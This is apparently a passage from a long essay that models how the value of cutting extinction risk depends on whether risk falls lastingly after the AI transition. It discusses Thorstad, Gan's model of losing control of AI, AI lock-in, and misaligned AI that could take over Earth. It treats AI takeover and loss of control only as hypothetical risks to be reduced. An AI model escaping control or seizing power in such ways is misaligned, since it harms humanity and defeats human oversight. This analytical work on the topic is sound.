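An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f prevents an extinction with probability fr. Multiplying both amounts by fr gives the value of the action:

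fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed fv, the value of the same cut in the Simple Model. Any astronomical value must therefore come from the safe period, whose contribution *High risk, low reward* calls the "crucial factor". If risk is 20% in each of two dangerous centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% relative cut gains 0.04v during the dangerous period and 16v afterwards.

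The paper calculates the value of that 10% cut for several lengths of the dangerous period, with r at 20% throughout.

| Later risk per century, q | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the risk afterwards makes no visible difference, because humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. The value is then 0.1v, the same as if the danger never ended.

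The paper uses a comparison to show why the length of a risky period matters. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, you would have a 64% chance of reaching Monday. It would make sense to spend a lot on improving those odds if you would probably have a long and happy life afterwards. If the same daily risk lasted a year, your chance of surviving would be less than one in 10³⁵. Making Saturday safer would hardly change that, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

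### A single dangerous century

The table starts at two centuries, but the usual story about AI has only one. If humanity survives the AI transition and risk falls straight afterwards, N is 1 and the formula reduces to

frv/q

When extinction risk this century is 20%, a 10% relative cut in it is worth 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% in each later century, and 20v if it falls to 0.1%. The 200-fold difference comes entirely from the risk after 2100, because the cut and this century's risk are the same in both cases.

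The fall in risk barely changes the present-person value, since few people alive today will live to see much of the safer period. The value ratio therefore rises from 12 to about 2,500.

With one dangerous century, a given relative cut in risk is worth more when the present risk is higher, as in the earlier formula for AI risk. With a longer dangerous period, a higher r makes each cut larger in percentage points but also makes humanity less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. The part of the value from the safe period is greatest when r equals 1/N, which is 20% for five dangerous centuries and 10% for ten. Raising r beyond that point lowers this part of the value, as Thorstad's argument would suggest.

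AI is treated this way because the transition may be a one-off danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's terms "step risk" for a one-off danger and "state risk" for a recurring one. The paper argues that total risk would probably stop rising after the first superintelligent AI is created, either because the catastrophe had already happened or because the AI could prevent all later ones.

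Recent models of AI risk often include a narrower version of this assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) counts the risk of permanently losing control of AI only during the takeoff period, when AI overtakes top human experts. It assumes that the risk ends after that, for example because an AI that surpasses the experts and is still under control can help align its successors.

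That is a reasonable simplification for deciding how much computing power to spend on safety research during the takeoff, but it isn't enough to produce the 200-fold difference. In the value formula, q covers extinction from all causes. If the risk from AI vanished and the other risks on Ord's list continued at about 7.4% per century, the 10% cut would be worth only 0.27v.

### Why depth matters more than a moderate delay

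Risk might not fall to 0.1% immediately after the AI transition. Suppose it is 7% per century, roughly the level of Ord's other risks, for three further centuries first. Humanity has a 0.93³, or 80%, chance of surviving them. The 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 16v rather than 20v, and the value ratio is about 2,100 rather than 2,500.

Changing the final level of risk has a much larger effect. If it is 1% rather than 0.1%, the cut is worth 2v rather than 20v. If it is 0.01%, the cut is worth 200v, or about 160v with the three-century delay. The cut is therefore worth eight times as much when risk falls to 0.01% after three centuries as when it falls to 0.1% at once.

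Carl Shulman made a similar point in a 2022 comment on *The discount rate is not zero*. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, and that this makes civilization's life expectancy "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%". For example, if a safe civilization would last a million years on average, an even chance of safety still gives an expected future of about half a million years. Halving the total matters little when the estimates in dispute differ by factors of a thousand.

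Also, if the AI transition carries a 20% risk whenever it happens, postponing it for three centuries means humanity still faces that risk once, not once per century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that the downside of waiting is longer exposure to other dangers.

But losses from delay compound. At a risk of 7% per century, the chance of survival falls to a tenth after about 32 centuries, which cancels the benefit of a tenfold lower final risk. At 20%, this takes only about ten centuries. How far risk falls matters more than how long the fall is delayed if the delay is a few centuries, but less if it is several thousand years.

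### Soon, deep and lasting

The time of perils hypothesis is sometimes defined loosely. Pablo, in the forum wiki entry *Duration of the time of perils*, describes it as the view that the present generation lives in a period of unusually high risk. That could be true even if risk later fell by only half, which would leave the value ratio at about 25. The argument depends on Thorstad's stronger version, in which risk soon falls by many orders of magnitude and stays low for the rest of history.

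How soon risk must fall to restore the gap depends on how dangerous the intervening centuries are, because people must survive the total risk of that period before they are safe. Harris, in *Summary*, an overview of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, describes the dangerous period as lasting less than 50 centuries and the later risk as below 1% per century. At 20% risk per century, these limits are far too generous, since even 20 dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% give only 0.4v. At 2%, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving all 50 centuries.

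The fall doesn't have to be sudden either. If risk starts at 20% per century and halves every hundred years without levelling off, humanity has about a 72% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it halves only every thousand years, the chance is about 4%. Muñoz Morán's Rethink Priorities report includes a gradual decline among its scenarios, but with the settings chosen there, a small cut in risk lasting one year is worth only 5% more than under constant high risk. That decline evidently comes too slowly to help much.

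How far risk must fall depends on how much of the original gap one wants to restore. A fall from 20% to 1% would leave the ratio at only 250. Eliminating all human-made risk would raise it to 25,000, on Ord's estimate of natural risk. To restore the ratio of 16 million from MacAskill's scenario of 500 million years on Earth, risk would have to fall well below one in five million per century, which would require protection from natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes as well as from human-made ones.

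For AI to bring about this fall in risk, according to a separate Rethink Priorities report on the time of perils, aligned AI (AI that reliably acts as people intend) would have to be capable of solving the other existential risks as well as the risk from misaligned AI, and would have to keep them solved indefinitely. An AI that made people much richer without making them much safer would not be enough.

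The depth of the fall matters more if value grows over time. If risk falls to q per century, the safe future is worth roughly 1/q centuries when value per century is constant, about 1/q² when it grows linearly, and about 6/q⁴ when it grows cubically. In the cubic case, a tenfold lower risk makes the safe future ten thousand times as valuable. In Muñoz Morán's simulations, moving from constant risk to a time of perils multiplies the value of a small, one-year cut in risk by about 18 if value is constant, 330 if it grows linearly and 160,000 if it grows cubically.

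Risk must also stay low for a very long time. Suppose it falls to 0.1% after this century but returns permanently to 20% a thousand years later. The 10% cut is then worth about 0.3v rather than 20v, and the value ratio is about 36. If risk stays low for 10,000 years, the cut is still worth only 2v. The expected future is a thousand centuries long only if risk stays low on that timescale, and a few safe centuries after the AI transition would be little evidence that it will.

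A single return to high risk lowers the value of reducing risk now by much less. Muñoz Morán treats the time of perils as a special case of a broader hypothesis, in which humanity faces one or more "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones. AI might be one, and an encounter with hostile aliens another. The report says that adding a second filter lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 25%, but its table implies a little under 20% for measures that last up to 500 years. For a measure lasting 2,000 years, the second filter raises the value, presumably because the measure then reduces risk during both filters.

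The hypothesis is incompatible with an endless series of filters. If one century in every ten carried a 20% risk and each of the other nine carried only 0.1%, the average would be a little over 2% per century. The value ratio would then be only a little over a hundred, even though humanity would be safe nine-tenths of the time.

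## Whether risk would fall after the AI transition

*High risk, low reward* considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space would cause a lasting fall in extinction risk, and finds the arguments for all three inconclusive. It sets AI aside in a footnote because AI raises questions too difficult to answer in one paper. Thorstad's case against the time of perils therefore leaves out the cause that people now discuss most. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a version of the hopeful view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage for humanity.

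A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper argued that extinction risk was low for most of human history, so a fall after this century would be no more surprising than risk staying high. By analogy, someone who catches a dangerous disease or comes under fire usually either dies or returns to roughly normal safety, and almost nobody repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of death. Another commenter replied that risk could also rise steadily, drift at random or swing up and down, and that because technology drives the danger, only a close look at technology can settle the question. The first commenter partly conceded the point.

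The medical comparison supports the view that risk would return to its old level, but not that it would fall below it. However, a return to natural risk alone would be enough to produce a value ratio of about 25,000.

### A single coordinating power

Much of the danger from technology comes from competition. A company may cut short its safety tests because a rival is about to launch a product, and a state may keep dangerous weapons because its enemies have them. *High risk, low reward* credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with one possible solution, in which AI leads to a single entity that controls human civilization and can manage existential risks. The entity could be a world government that uses AI, a permanent alliance or an AI system. Without rivals, it would have no competitive reason to take such risks, and it could monitor every laboratory on Earth.

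Whether such a power would emerge soon depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the group expects about 18 months to pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The rival would therefore enter this period well before the leader finished it, and several powers might finish it with similar systems. A short lead could still be decisive, because in Gan's scenario research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Governments could also create a single authority by agreement.

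If rival powers remain, advanced AI might make the world more dangerous. Rethink Priorities notes that AI could speed up arms races, and that wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters, even for a very capable system.

If one power wins, nobody may be able to correct its mistakes. Forethought describes the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work) as a moment when a distribution of power or a set of values could become effectively permanent. A cruel regime could then last as long as a good one, and each century that humanity survived under it might be worth little or be worse than nothing. If half of the futures in which humanity survives were worthless and the rest were as good as people hope, the longtermist value of survival would only halve. Futures worse than extinction would subtract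 from the total and could cancel it.

### Defensive technology

Risk could also fall without a single ruler if defence became easier than attack. Shulman's 2022 comment gave seven reasons to expect the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, and the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry reproduces them. Wealth and technology would protect people against natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter. Local production would let industry recover after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

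The list covers nearly everything in Ord's estimate, but protection against natural disasters would remove a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Most of the fall in risk would have to come from the treaties and the defences against engineered disease and misaligned AI. The items also describe what defenders could do, without showing that they will stay ahead of attackers.

Rethink Priorities describes two ways AI could keep people safe from engineered disease. Technology could turn out to favour defence over attack, though existing evidence cannot settle whether it will. If it favours attack, AI could stop everyone who might use it to cause harm, but this might take more surveillance than people would accept.

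Solving alignment might not be enough either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence confers, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control. A superintelligence that did exactly what its users wanted could still show them how to build a new kind of weapon. Nielsen adds that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

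If AI put a species-ending weapon within reach of a thousand groups, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year, extinction risk would be about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% per century. Defences that stopped 90% of attacks would reduce the risk to about 1% per century, where the value ratio is about 250, and defences that stopped 99% would reduce it to about 0.1%, where the ratio is about 2,500. The defences would have to keep working as new weapons appeared and more groups could afford them. Developers can train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but this protects people only while nobody can obtain a capable system without the safeguard.

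The danger would end sooner if the number of possible dangerous inventions were finite. In the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, one commenter suggested that technological growth probably has an upper limit. If AI reached that limit within a century or two, no new weapons would appear afterwards, and defenders could prepare for a fixed list of threats. But nobody knows where the limit is, and the weapons already discovered would still exist.

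### Institutions that AI keeps stable

Even a very large fall in risk restores the gap only if it lasts for many thousands of years, and human institutions rarely last that long. Founders die, and their successors have other aims or interpret the old rules differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI could change this. An institution run by AI could keep an exact record of its goals, store copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

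According to Rethink Priorities, the paper suggests that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand any misaligned system that appeared later, but Rethink Priorities considers this speculative. It is unclear how capable the AI would have to be, or which freedoms people would have to give up for its protection. Its values could also drift from those of the people it serves, or somebody could corrupt it. Even an AI that faithfully carries out its developers' intentions is dangerous if the developers want to do harm or if terrorists take control of it.

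The institution would need a very low failure rate to keep the value ratio high. Suppose extinction risk is 0.1% per century while the institution works and returns permanently to 20% when it fails. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 each year, the ratio is about 240, compared with 2,500 if the institution never failed. Even at that failure rate, it would last 10,000 years on average, roughly twice the time since the first states appeared. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, the ratio is about 1,250.

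*AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about what is possible. Governments might not agree to create an institution they could never undo, and people who worry most about permanent mistakes have good reason to oppose one.

### Whether each new generation renews the danger

One reason to expect risk to fall after the AI transition, even if nothing protects humanity afterward, is that humanity goes through the transition only once. But developers will presumably keep building stronger systems, and each one might bring a similar danger.

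Gan models two kinds of AI risk. Step risk comes from each advance to a model whose properties nobody yet knows, and state risk accumulates every month that a model is in use. A pause in development removes step risk while the pause lasts, but state risk continues. Risk will be low after the transition only if both become small.

Suppose the first AI system more capable than humans carries a 10% risk of extinction. If every later generation of AI systems carries the same risk, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten generations. If each generation is half as dangerous as the one before, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving all of them, however many there are.

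In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, and the results depend on how much of this knowledge carries over. Gan also studies a ceiling of about 1% a month on the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. To meet it in the main scenario, safety research must cut the risk from the most capable model by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. A steady risk of 1% a month would still add up to a 70% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and bringing it down to 0.1% per century would take about fourteen more halvings.

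In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months when a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, so fourteen halvings might take less than three and a half years. This calculation extends the model far beyond the period it was built for and assumes that AI systems stop becoming more dangerous in the meantime. The 2.9-month figure also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

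Rethink Priorities lists five conditions that must all hold for AI to end the dangerous period: aligned AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, stop any misaligned AI that appears later, stay aligned, never come under the control of anyone with bad intentions, and never be defeated by an unforeseen danger. If these conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 3%. It would be 24% if each had a 75% chance, and 59% if each had a 90% chance.

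The true chance is probably higher than such multiplication suggests, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that a system that can handle the other existential risks is also more likely to be able to prevent misaligned AI. This helps explain how Shulman can put the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. Rethink Priorities suggests a probability below 1% for the full argument that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. That figure is not an estimate of the chance that risk will fall, because the argument has 18 premises, including claims about ethics, animals and digital minds.

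### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Economists have proposed a cause that does not depend on AI. In some countries, pollution has risen during industrialization and fallen once people became rich enough to care more about clean air than about buying more goods. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applies the idea to existential risk. People in the model divide their work between producing consumption goods and producing safety, and the hazard rate is

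δ = δ̄ × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises risk and how strongly safety lowers it.

If β is larger than ε, economic growth makes the world safer even if the share of resources devoted to safety stays the same. If ε is larger, growth makes the world more dangerous unless people move resources into safety. In the model they do, because they value staying alive more, relative to further consumption, as they get richer. But if ε exceeds β by too much, risk grows faster than safety research can reduce it, and catastrophe is certain whatever society does.

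The model gives a reason to expect risk to fall only if research is productive enough. Catastrophe is certain if (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of research productivity that economists put between 0.5 and 2. Aschenbrenner thinks the low end may be more realistic, in which case an ε of 0.75 and any β below 0.5 would doom humanity. He thinks ε is probably larger than β, since risk seems to have risen over the past century even though people were making more effort to reduce it, and he calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

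Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a rewritten version of the paper, use a simpler equation:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much society could consume, and x is the fraction of that potential consumption that takes place. Society can lower x by banning risky technologies or spending on safety. New technology raises risk if x stays the same, because α is positive. But β is larger than α, so society could lower the risk by keeping its consumption constant and putting all the gains from new technology into safety.

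Survival then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, and less than the doubling before it when γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that a society following the best policy has a chance of never destroying itself only if γ is greater than 1. They use 1.5, and most of the evidence they cite supports a value above 1.

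Such a society gives up consumption until the well-being it would gain from 1% more consumption equals the expected loss from the added risk. That loss is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. As people become richer, the gain from another 1% shrinks towards zero while the future remains valuable, so the hazard rate must also fall towards zero. This result holds even if people care little about the distant future. A similar curve can appear when the risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them.

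In the paper's simulation, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, but the total risk stays limited because the decline never stops. If only natural risk eventually remained, at Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about 650,000 years and the value ratio would be about 16,000.

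For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard rate must fall quickly enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Thorstad said in a forum reply that most models require risk to keep falling exponentially or faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a slower fall can be enough if the hazard rate falls faster than 1/t, where t is time. Even slower declines can restore much of the gap. If risk were 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the one after and so on, humanity would eventually go extinct but would still have about a 14% chance of lasting a million years, enough to put the value ratio in the thousands.

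### Objections to the wealth model

*High risk, low reward* calls the 2019 model one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but questions whether consumption is the main source of danger. Most people who think existential risk is high worry about AI and engineered diseases, and those dangers grow with technology. Technology also affects safety work directly, and can make it dangerous. For example, technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Ord thinks deflection research may be a bad idea for this reason.

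Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism, and its hazard rate does depend directly on technology as well as on consumption. But they assume, without deriving it from evidence, that β is larger than α, which means that society can always make new technology safe by giving up enough of the gains. If society cannot do this, perhaps because safety technologies bring new dangers, the model implies that catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

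*High risk, low reward* also doubts that societies will spend the right amount on safety. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it, and short election cycles and cognitive biases lead governments to neglect the future. In the model, reducing risk requires very large sacrifices. With the simulation's settings, x, the share of possible consumption that people keep, falls by 1.2% a year in the long run. People would be giving up 70% of what they could consume after a century and 91% after two, though they would still be getting richer because technology would grow faster than x fell. If society never responded, the hazard rate would keep rising by 2% a year, and humanity would have about a 7% chance of lasting another 200 years.

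A further problem is that the model has a single planner for the whole world, so it leaves out competition. Such a planner would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, yet nine countries have them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to develop AI. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on how much the firms already have. Greater wealth therefore does not necessarily reduce risk when the people spending it are competing.

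Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that severe and lasting policy failures could change their results. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of their paper, still concludes that some technological growth usually minimizes total risk, because dangerous technologies already exist and stagnation would leave people exposed to them.

If AI raised growth to 10% a year, risk in the newer model would halve about every 35 years in the long run, rather than every 170. But society would also have to increase its sacrifices five times as quickly, and governments may not be able to change laws and budgets at that speed.

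The model shows that risk could fall without any special concern for future generations, though not that it will. People who valued only their own lives and those of their contemporaries would want to spend more on safety as they became richer. If risk stayed high, it would mean that they could not coordinate to do so, or that no amount of spending could make them safe.

### Wiser institutions

Sagan thought the underlying problem was that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has not yet developed prudence, patience and self-discipline, and hopes that civilization as a whole can acquire these virtues even if individuals change little. Bostrom suggested that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks.

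*High risk, low reward* replies that nobody has explained how such changes would cut risk enough. Thorstad considers unity as an example. A government that now protects only its own citizens would have more reason to prevent extinction if it had to protect everyone. For a country with 5% of the world's population, though, that reason would be at most twenty times as strong. Even if risk then fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the value ratio would be only about 250.

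But this calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity, which is that it would reduce the danger itself. Countries that trusted one another would have less reason to build dangerous weapons or rush AI development. How much risk would remain depends on how much comes from rivalry between countries rather than from accidents, small groups and AI systems themselves.

Making governments more patient faces a similar difficulty. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations or set up citizens' assemblies to represent them, and many of these reforms have led governments to pay more attention to climate change. Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. Such reforms could lower risk somewhat, but they are unlikely to cut it a hundredfold within a few centuries unless something else, such as AI, makes people much better at making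 and keeping agreements.

### Space settlement

A species that lives on many planets can survive the loss of one. Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to settle space for this reason, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. Elon Musk gives this protection as one of his main reasons for wanting to colonize Mars.

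The protection from settling other planets depends on whether disasters on different planets are independent. Suppose each planet has a 20% risk of losing its whole population in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing two planets in the same century is 4%, and the chance of losing five is about 0.03%. But if half of the 20% comes from dangers that would reach every planet, no number of settlements can bring humanity's risk below about 10% per century. At that level of risk, the value ratio is only about 25.

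Settling Mars could protect humanity against asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which would almost never devastate two planets at once, but these make up very little of the total risk. *High risk, low reward* doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI capable of taking over the Earth, or that people who had released a disease to kill everyone on Earth would be unable to send it to other planets. A journey of several months might keep out an accidental outbreak, since infected travellers would fall ill on the way, but it would not stop a deliberate attack. The colony would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. Some writers think settling space could increase the danger by creating new military conflicts.

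Distances between stars offer better protection. Nothing travels faster than light, so people several light years away might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading towards them. But settling other star systems would take thousands of years. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving the first thousand years. At 7.4%, the level implied by Ord's estimates without AI, the chance is 46%. Advanced AI could make settlement much faster, but people would have to survive the AI transition first. Space settlement is therefore more plausible as a way to keep risk low over very long periods than as the cause of the initial fall.

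## How uncertainty about future risk affects the ratio

Every value ratio so far uses a single figure for later extinction risk, but nobody knows that figure. Someone might think the danger will probably last but still give some chance to lasting safety. That person needs one ratio that accounts for both possibilities. Calculating it from the average of the two risk levels gives an answer that is far too low.

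### Averaging futures instead of risks

Suppose there is a 90% chance that extinction risk stays at 20% per century forever after the AI transition, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century forever. Humanity can expect to last another 448 years in the first case and about a million years in the second. The average risk is 18% per century. At that level, the formula 1 + m/M, from Growiec and Prettner's model, gives a ratio of about 14, only slightly more than the 12 it gives if risk is certain to stay at 20%.

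But 18% isn't one of the possibilities. The valuable thing here is years of human life, so the right average is of the two expected lengths:

0.9 × 448 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 ≈ 100,400 years

People alive today can expect to live 36.7 more years in the dangerous case and 40 in the safe one, or 37 on average. Dividing 100,400 by 37 gives a ratio of about 2,700, roughly 200 times the ratio from averaging the risks.

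The two methods disagree because the expected length of humanity's future is 1/M, so a change in the annual risk M affects it much more when M is low. Halving an annual risk of 0.2% adds 500 years, while halving one of 0.0002% adds 500,000.

The table repeats the calculation for several credences, or degrees of belief, in the safe case. The last column gives the constant risk that would produce the same expected future.

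| Credence in 0.01% per century | Expected future, years | Value ratio | Share of expected future from the safe case | Equivalent constant risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 448 | 12 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1,450 | 39 | 69% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 10,400 | 284 | 96% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 100,400 | 2,700 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1 million | 25,000 | 100% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the population stays at its present size, every year of life counts equally, the averted extinction would have happened now, and people alive today would have 40 years left if extinction were impossible. They also assume that the credence in lasting safety applies to the situations in which the safety programme prevents extinction. A world that only narrowly avoids an AI catastrophe may handle later dangers badly too. Someone who gives lasting safety a 10% chance overall might give it only 5% in such a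 world, which would halve the ratio.

A credence of about one in 2,200 in the safe case doubles the ratio from 12 to 24, and the ratio stays below 100 only if that credence is below about 0.3%. The result depends just as much on the level of risk in the safe case. With a 10% credence, the ratio is about 280 if that risk is 0.1% per century, but only 38 if it is 1%.

### Weitzman's result on discount rates

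The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. His 1998 paper *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* considers environmental projects whose benefits arrive centuries later, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply. He proposed averaging the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves.

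For example, a dollar received in 200 years is worth nearly 14 cents today at an interest rate of 1%, but less than a hundredth of a cent at 5%. If the two rates are equally likely, it is worth about 7 cents on average. At the average rate of 3%, it would be worth about a quarter of a cent. Over longer periods, compound interest shrinks the present values at higher rates to almost nothing. Weitzman proved that the rate implied by the average present value falls towards the lowest possible rate as the period lengthens.

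With extinction, the probability that humanity is still alive takes the place of the discount factor. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that someone who is unsure how high a constant risk is should treat it as falling over time, because long survival is evidence that the risk was low all along. Someone who starts with a 1% credence in the safe case should raise it to about 47% if humanity survives another twenty centuries, and the expected risk for the century after that would be 11%. After fifty centuries, the expected risk would be about 0.04%.

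*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay that criticizes Thorstad, applies this reasoning to two economists' estimates. The Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which the essay considers much too pessimistic. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and one a tenth as high are equally credible, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years. That is equivalent to a risk of 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's 0.01% than to Stern's 0.1%. It gives a value ratio of about 140.

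Most people's uncertainty covers a range of risks, not just two. If later risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 20% per century, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the ratio would be about 3,300. A known risk of about 0.5%, the middle of that range on a log scale, would give a ratio of only 530.

If the range of possible annual risks extends to zero, humanity's average survival time can become infinite. Weitzman's later chapter, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, reaches a similar result for climate change, where the expected harm grows without limit if the discount rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. But a limit on how long humanity can last makes the average finite, and it can be far shorter than the limit itself. For example, if the annual risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the equivalent of 20% per century, and life on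 Earth must end after a billion years, humanity could expect to last about 6,800 years and the ratio would be about 180.

Weitzman's result also depends on the low rate lasting. It holds approximately if low rates persist for a very long time, but eventually fails if they always return to normal. The same limitation applies to a safe period after the AI transition.

### A small chance of safety as a reply to Thorstad

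Thorstad calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) replies that this doesn't show that the future has low expected value. Even if someone is 99% confident in a model with low stakes, he argues, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes would still make the expected stakes high. A critic would therefore have to show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". Chappell allows one exception, where an equally credible scenario with enormous negative value cancels the positive one.

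*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, December 2025) makes a similar argument with numbers. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no extinction risk, and that if people avert one catastrophe, there is only a 10% chance that nothing else kills them before they get there. Averting the catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of its value if safety were certain to follow.

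Adelstein thinks the stakes remain very large despite this reduction. One of Bostrom's estimates allows for about 10⁵² future lives. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and applying the two 10% figures leaves 10⁴⁶. Neither figure is especially optimistic. At 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 10% chance of surviving ten centuries, so the argument holds even if safety takes that long to arrive.

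Reducing the ratio by a factor of 100 matters more when the ratio is smaller to begin with. It would reduce the ratio of 16 million from MacAskill's scenario to 160,000, and the ratio of 25,000 for a million-year future to 250, close to the figure for a 1% credence in the table. A ratio of 250 is still about twenty times the ratio under persistent high risk, so Adelstein's point holds without Bostrom's estimates. But a ratio in the hundreds is much smaller than implied by the usual claim that the future matters astronomically more than the present.

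One commenter on Chappell's post argued that giving lasting safety a 10% chance, though it sounds more modest than giving it a chance of 10⁻²⁰, also sounds overconfident, because it requires believing that humanity's risk in some distant century will be minute. The commenter later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk in century N needs to fall only as fast as 1/N for the expected future to be infinite.

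The commenter may have given up too easily. If the risk is exactly 1/N in every century after the first, humanity has a 1/N chance of surviving N centuries, and the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... This sum grows without limit, but it reaches only about 17 after a billion years. If each of these risks were a fifth as high, the total over the same period would be about half a million centuries. A better answer to the objection is that people should expect very low risk in a distant century if humanity gets that far. By the earlier calculation, even someone who begins 99% sure of persistent high risk should expect low risk if humanity survives another fifty centuries.

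Another commenter accepted that Adelstein's arguments might succeed but thought they changed the case for safety work. The simple case is that technology is dangerous, the future could contain a great many people, and reducing the danger is therefore extremely valuable. Adelstein's version also depends on a technology that could remove nearly all other risks if people handled it well. The commenter expected this premise to put off many funders, and anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. They also complained that almost no serious estimates of the value of longtermist work account for these complications.

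The objection doesn't change the calculation, since the 10% figures already allow for the extra premise being false. But if nearly all of the expected value comes from the safe case, supporters' argument depends as much on evidence about whether AI would make later centuries safe as on evidence about whether AI is dangerous now.

A third commenter addressed Adelstein's further claim that the expected value of the future is infinite. If one action has some chance of leading to infinite value, so does every other action, including doing nothing. Infinite value therefore gives no reason to prefer safety work.

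### Thorstad's answers

In 2022, a reader of the forum version of Thorstad's paper raised the small-chance point. Thorstad conceded that on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would give astronomical value. But he added that much depends on the form the safety takes. If risk falls but periodically rises again, the expected future is much shorter than if it stays low. For example, giving 10% credence to the earlier case, in which risk is 20% in one century out of every ten and 0.1% in the others, raises the value ratio only from 12 to about 23.

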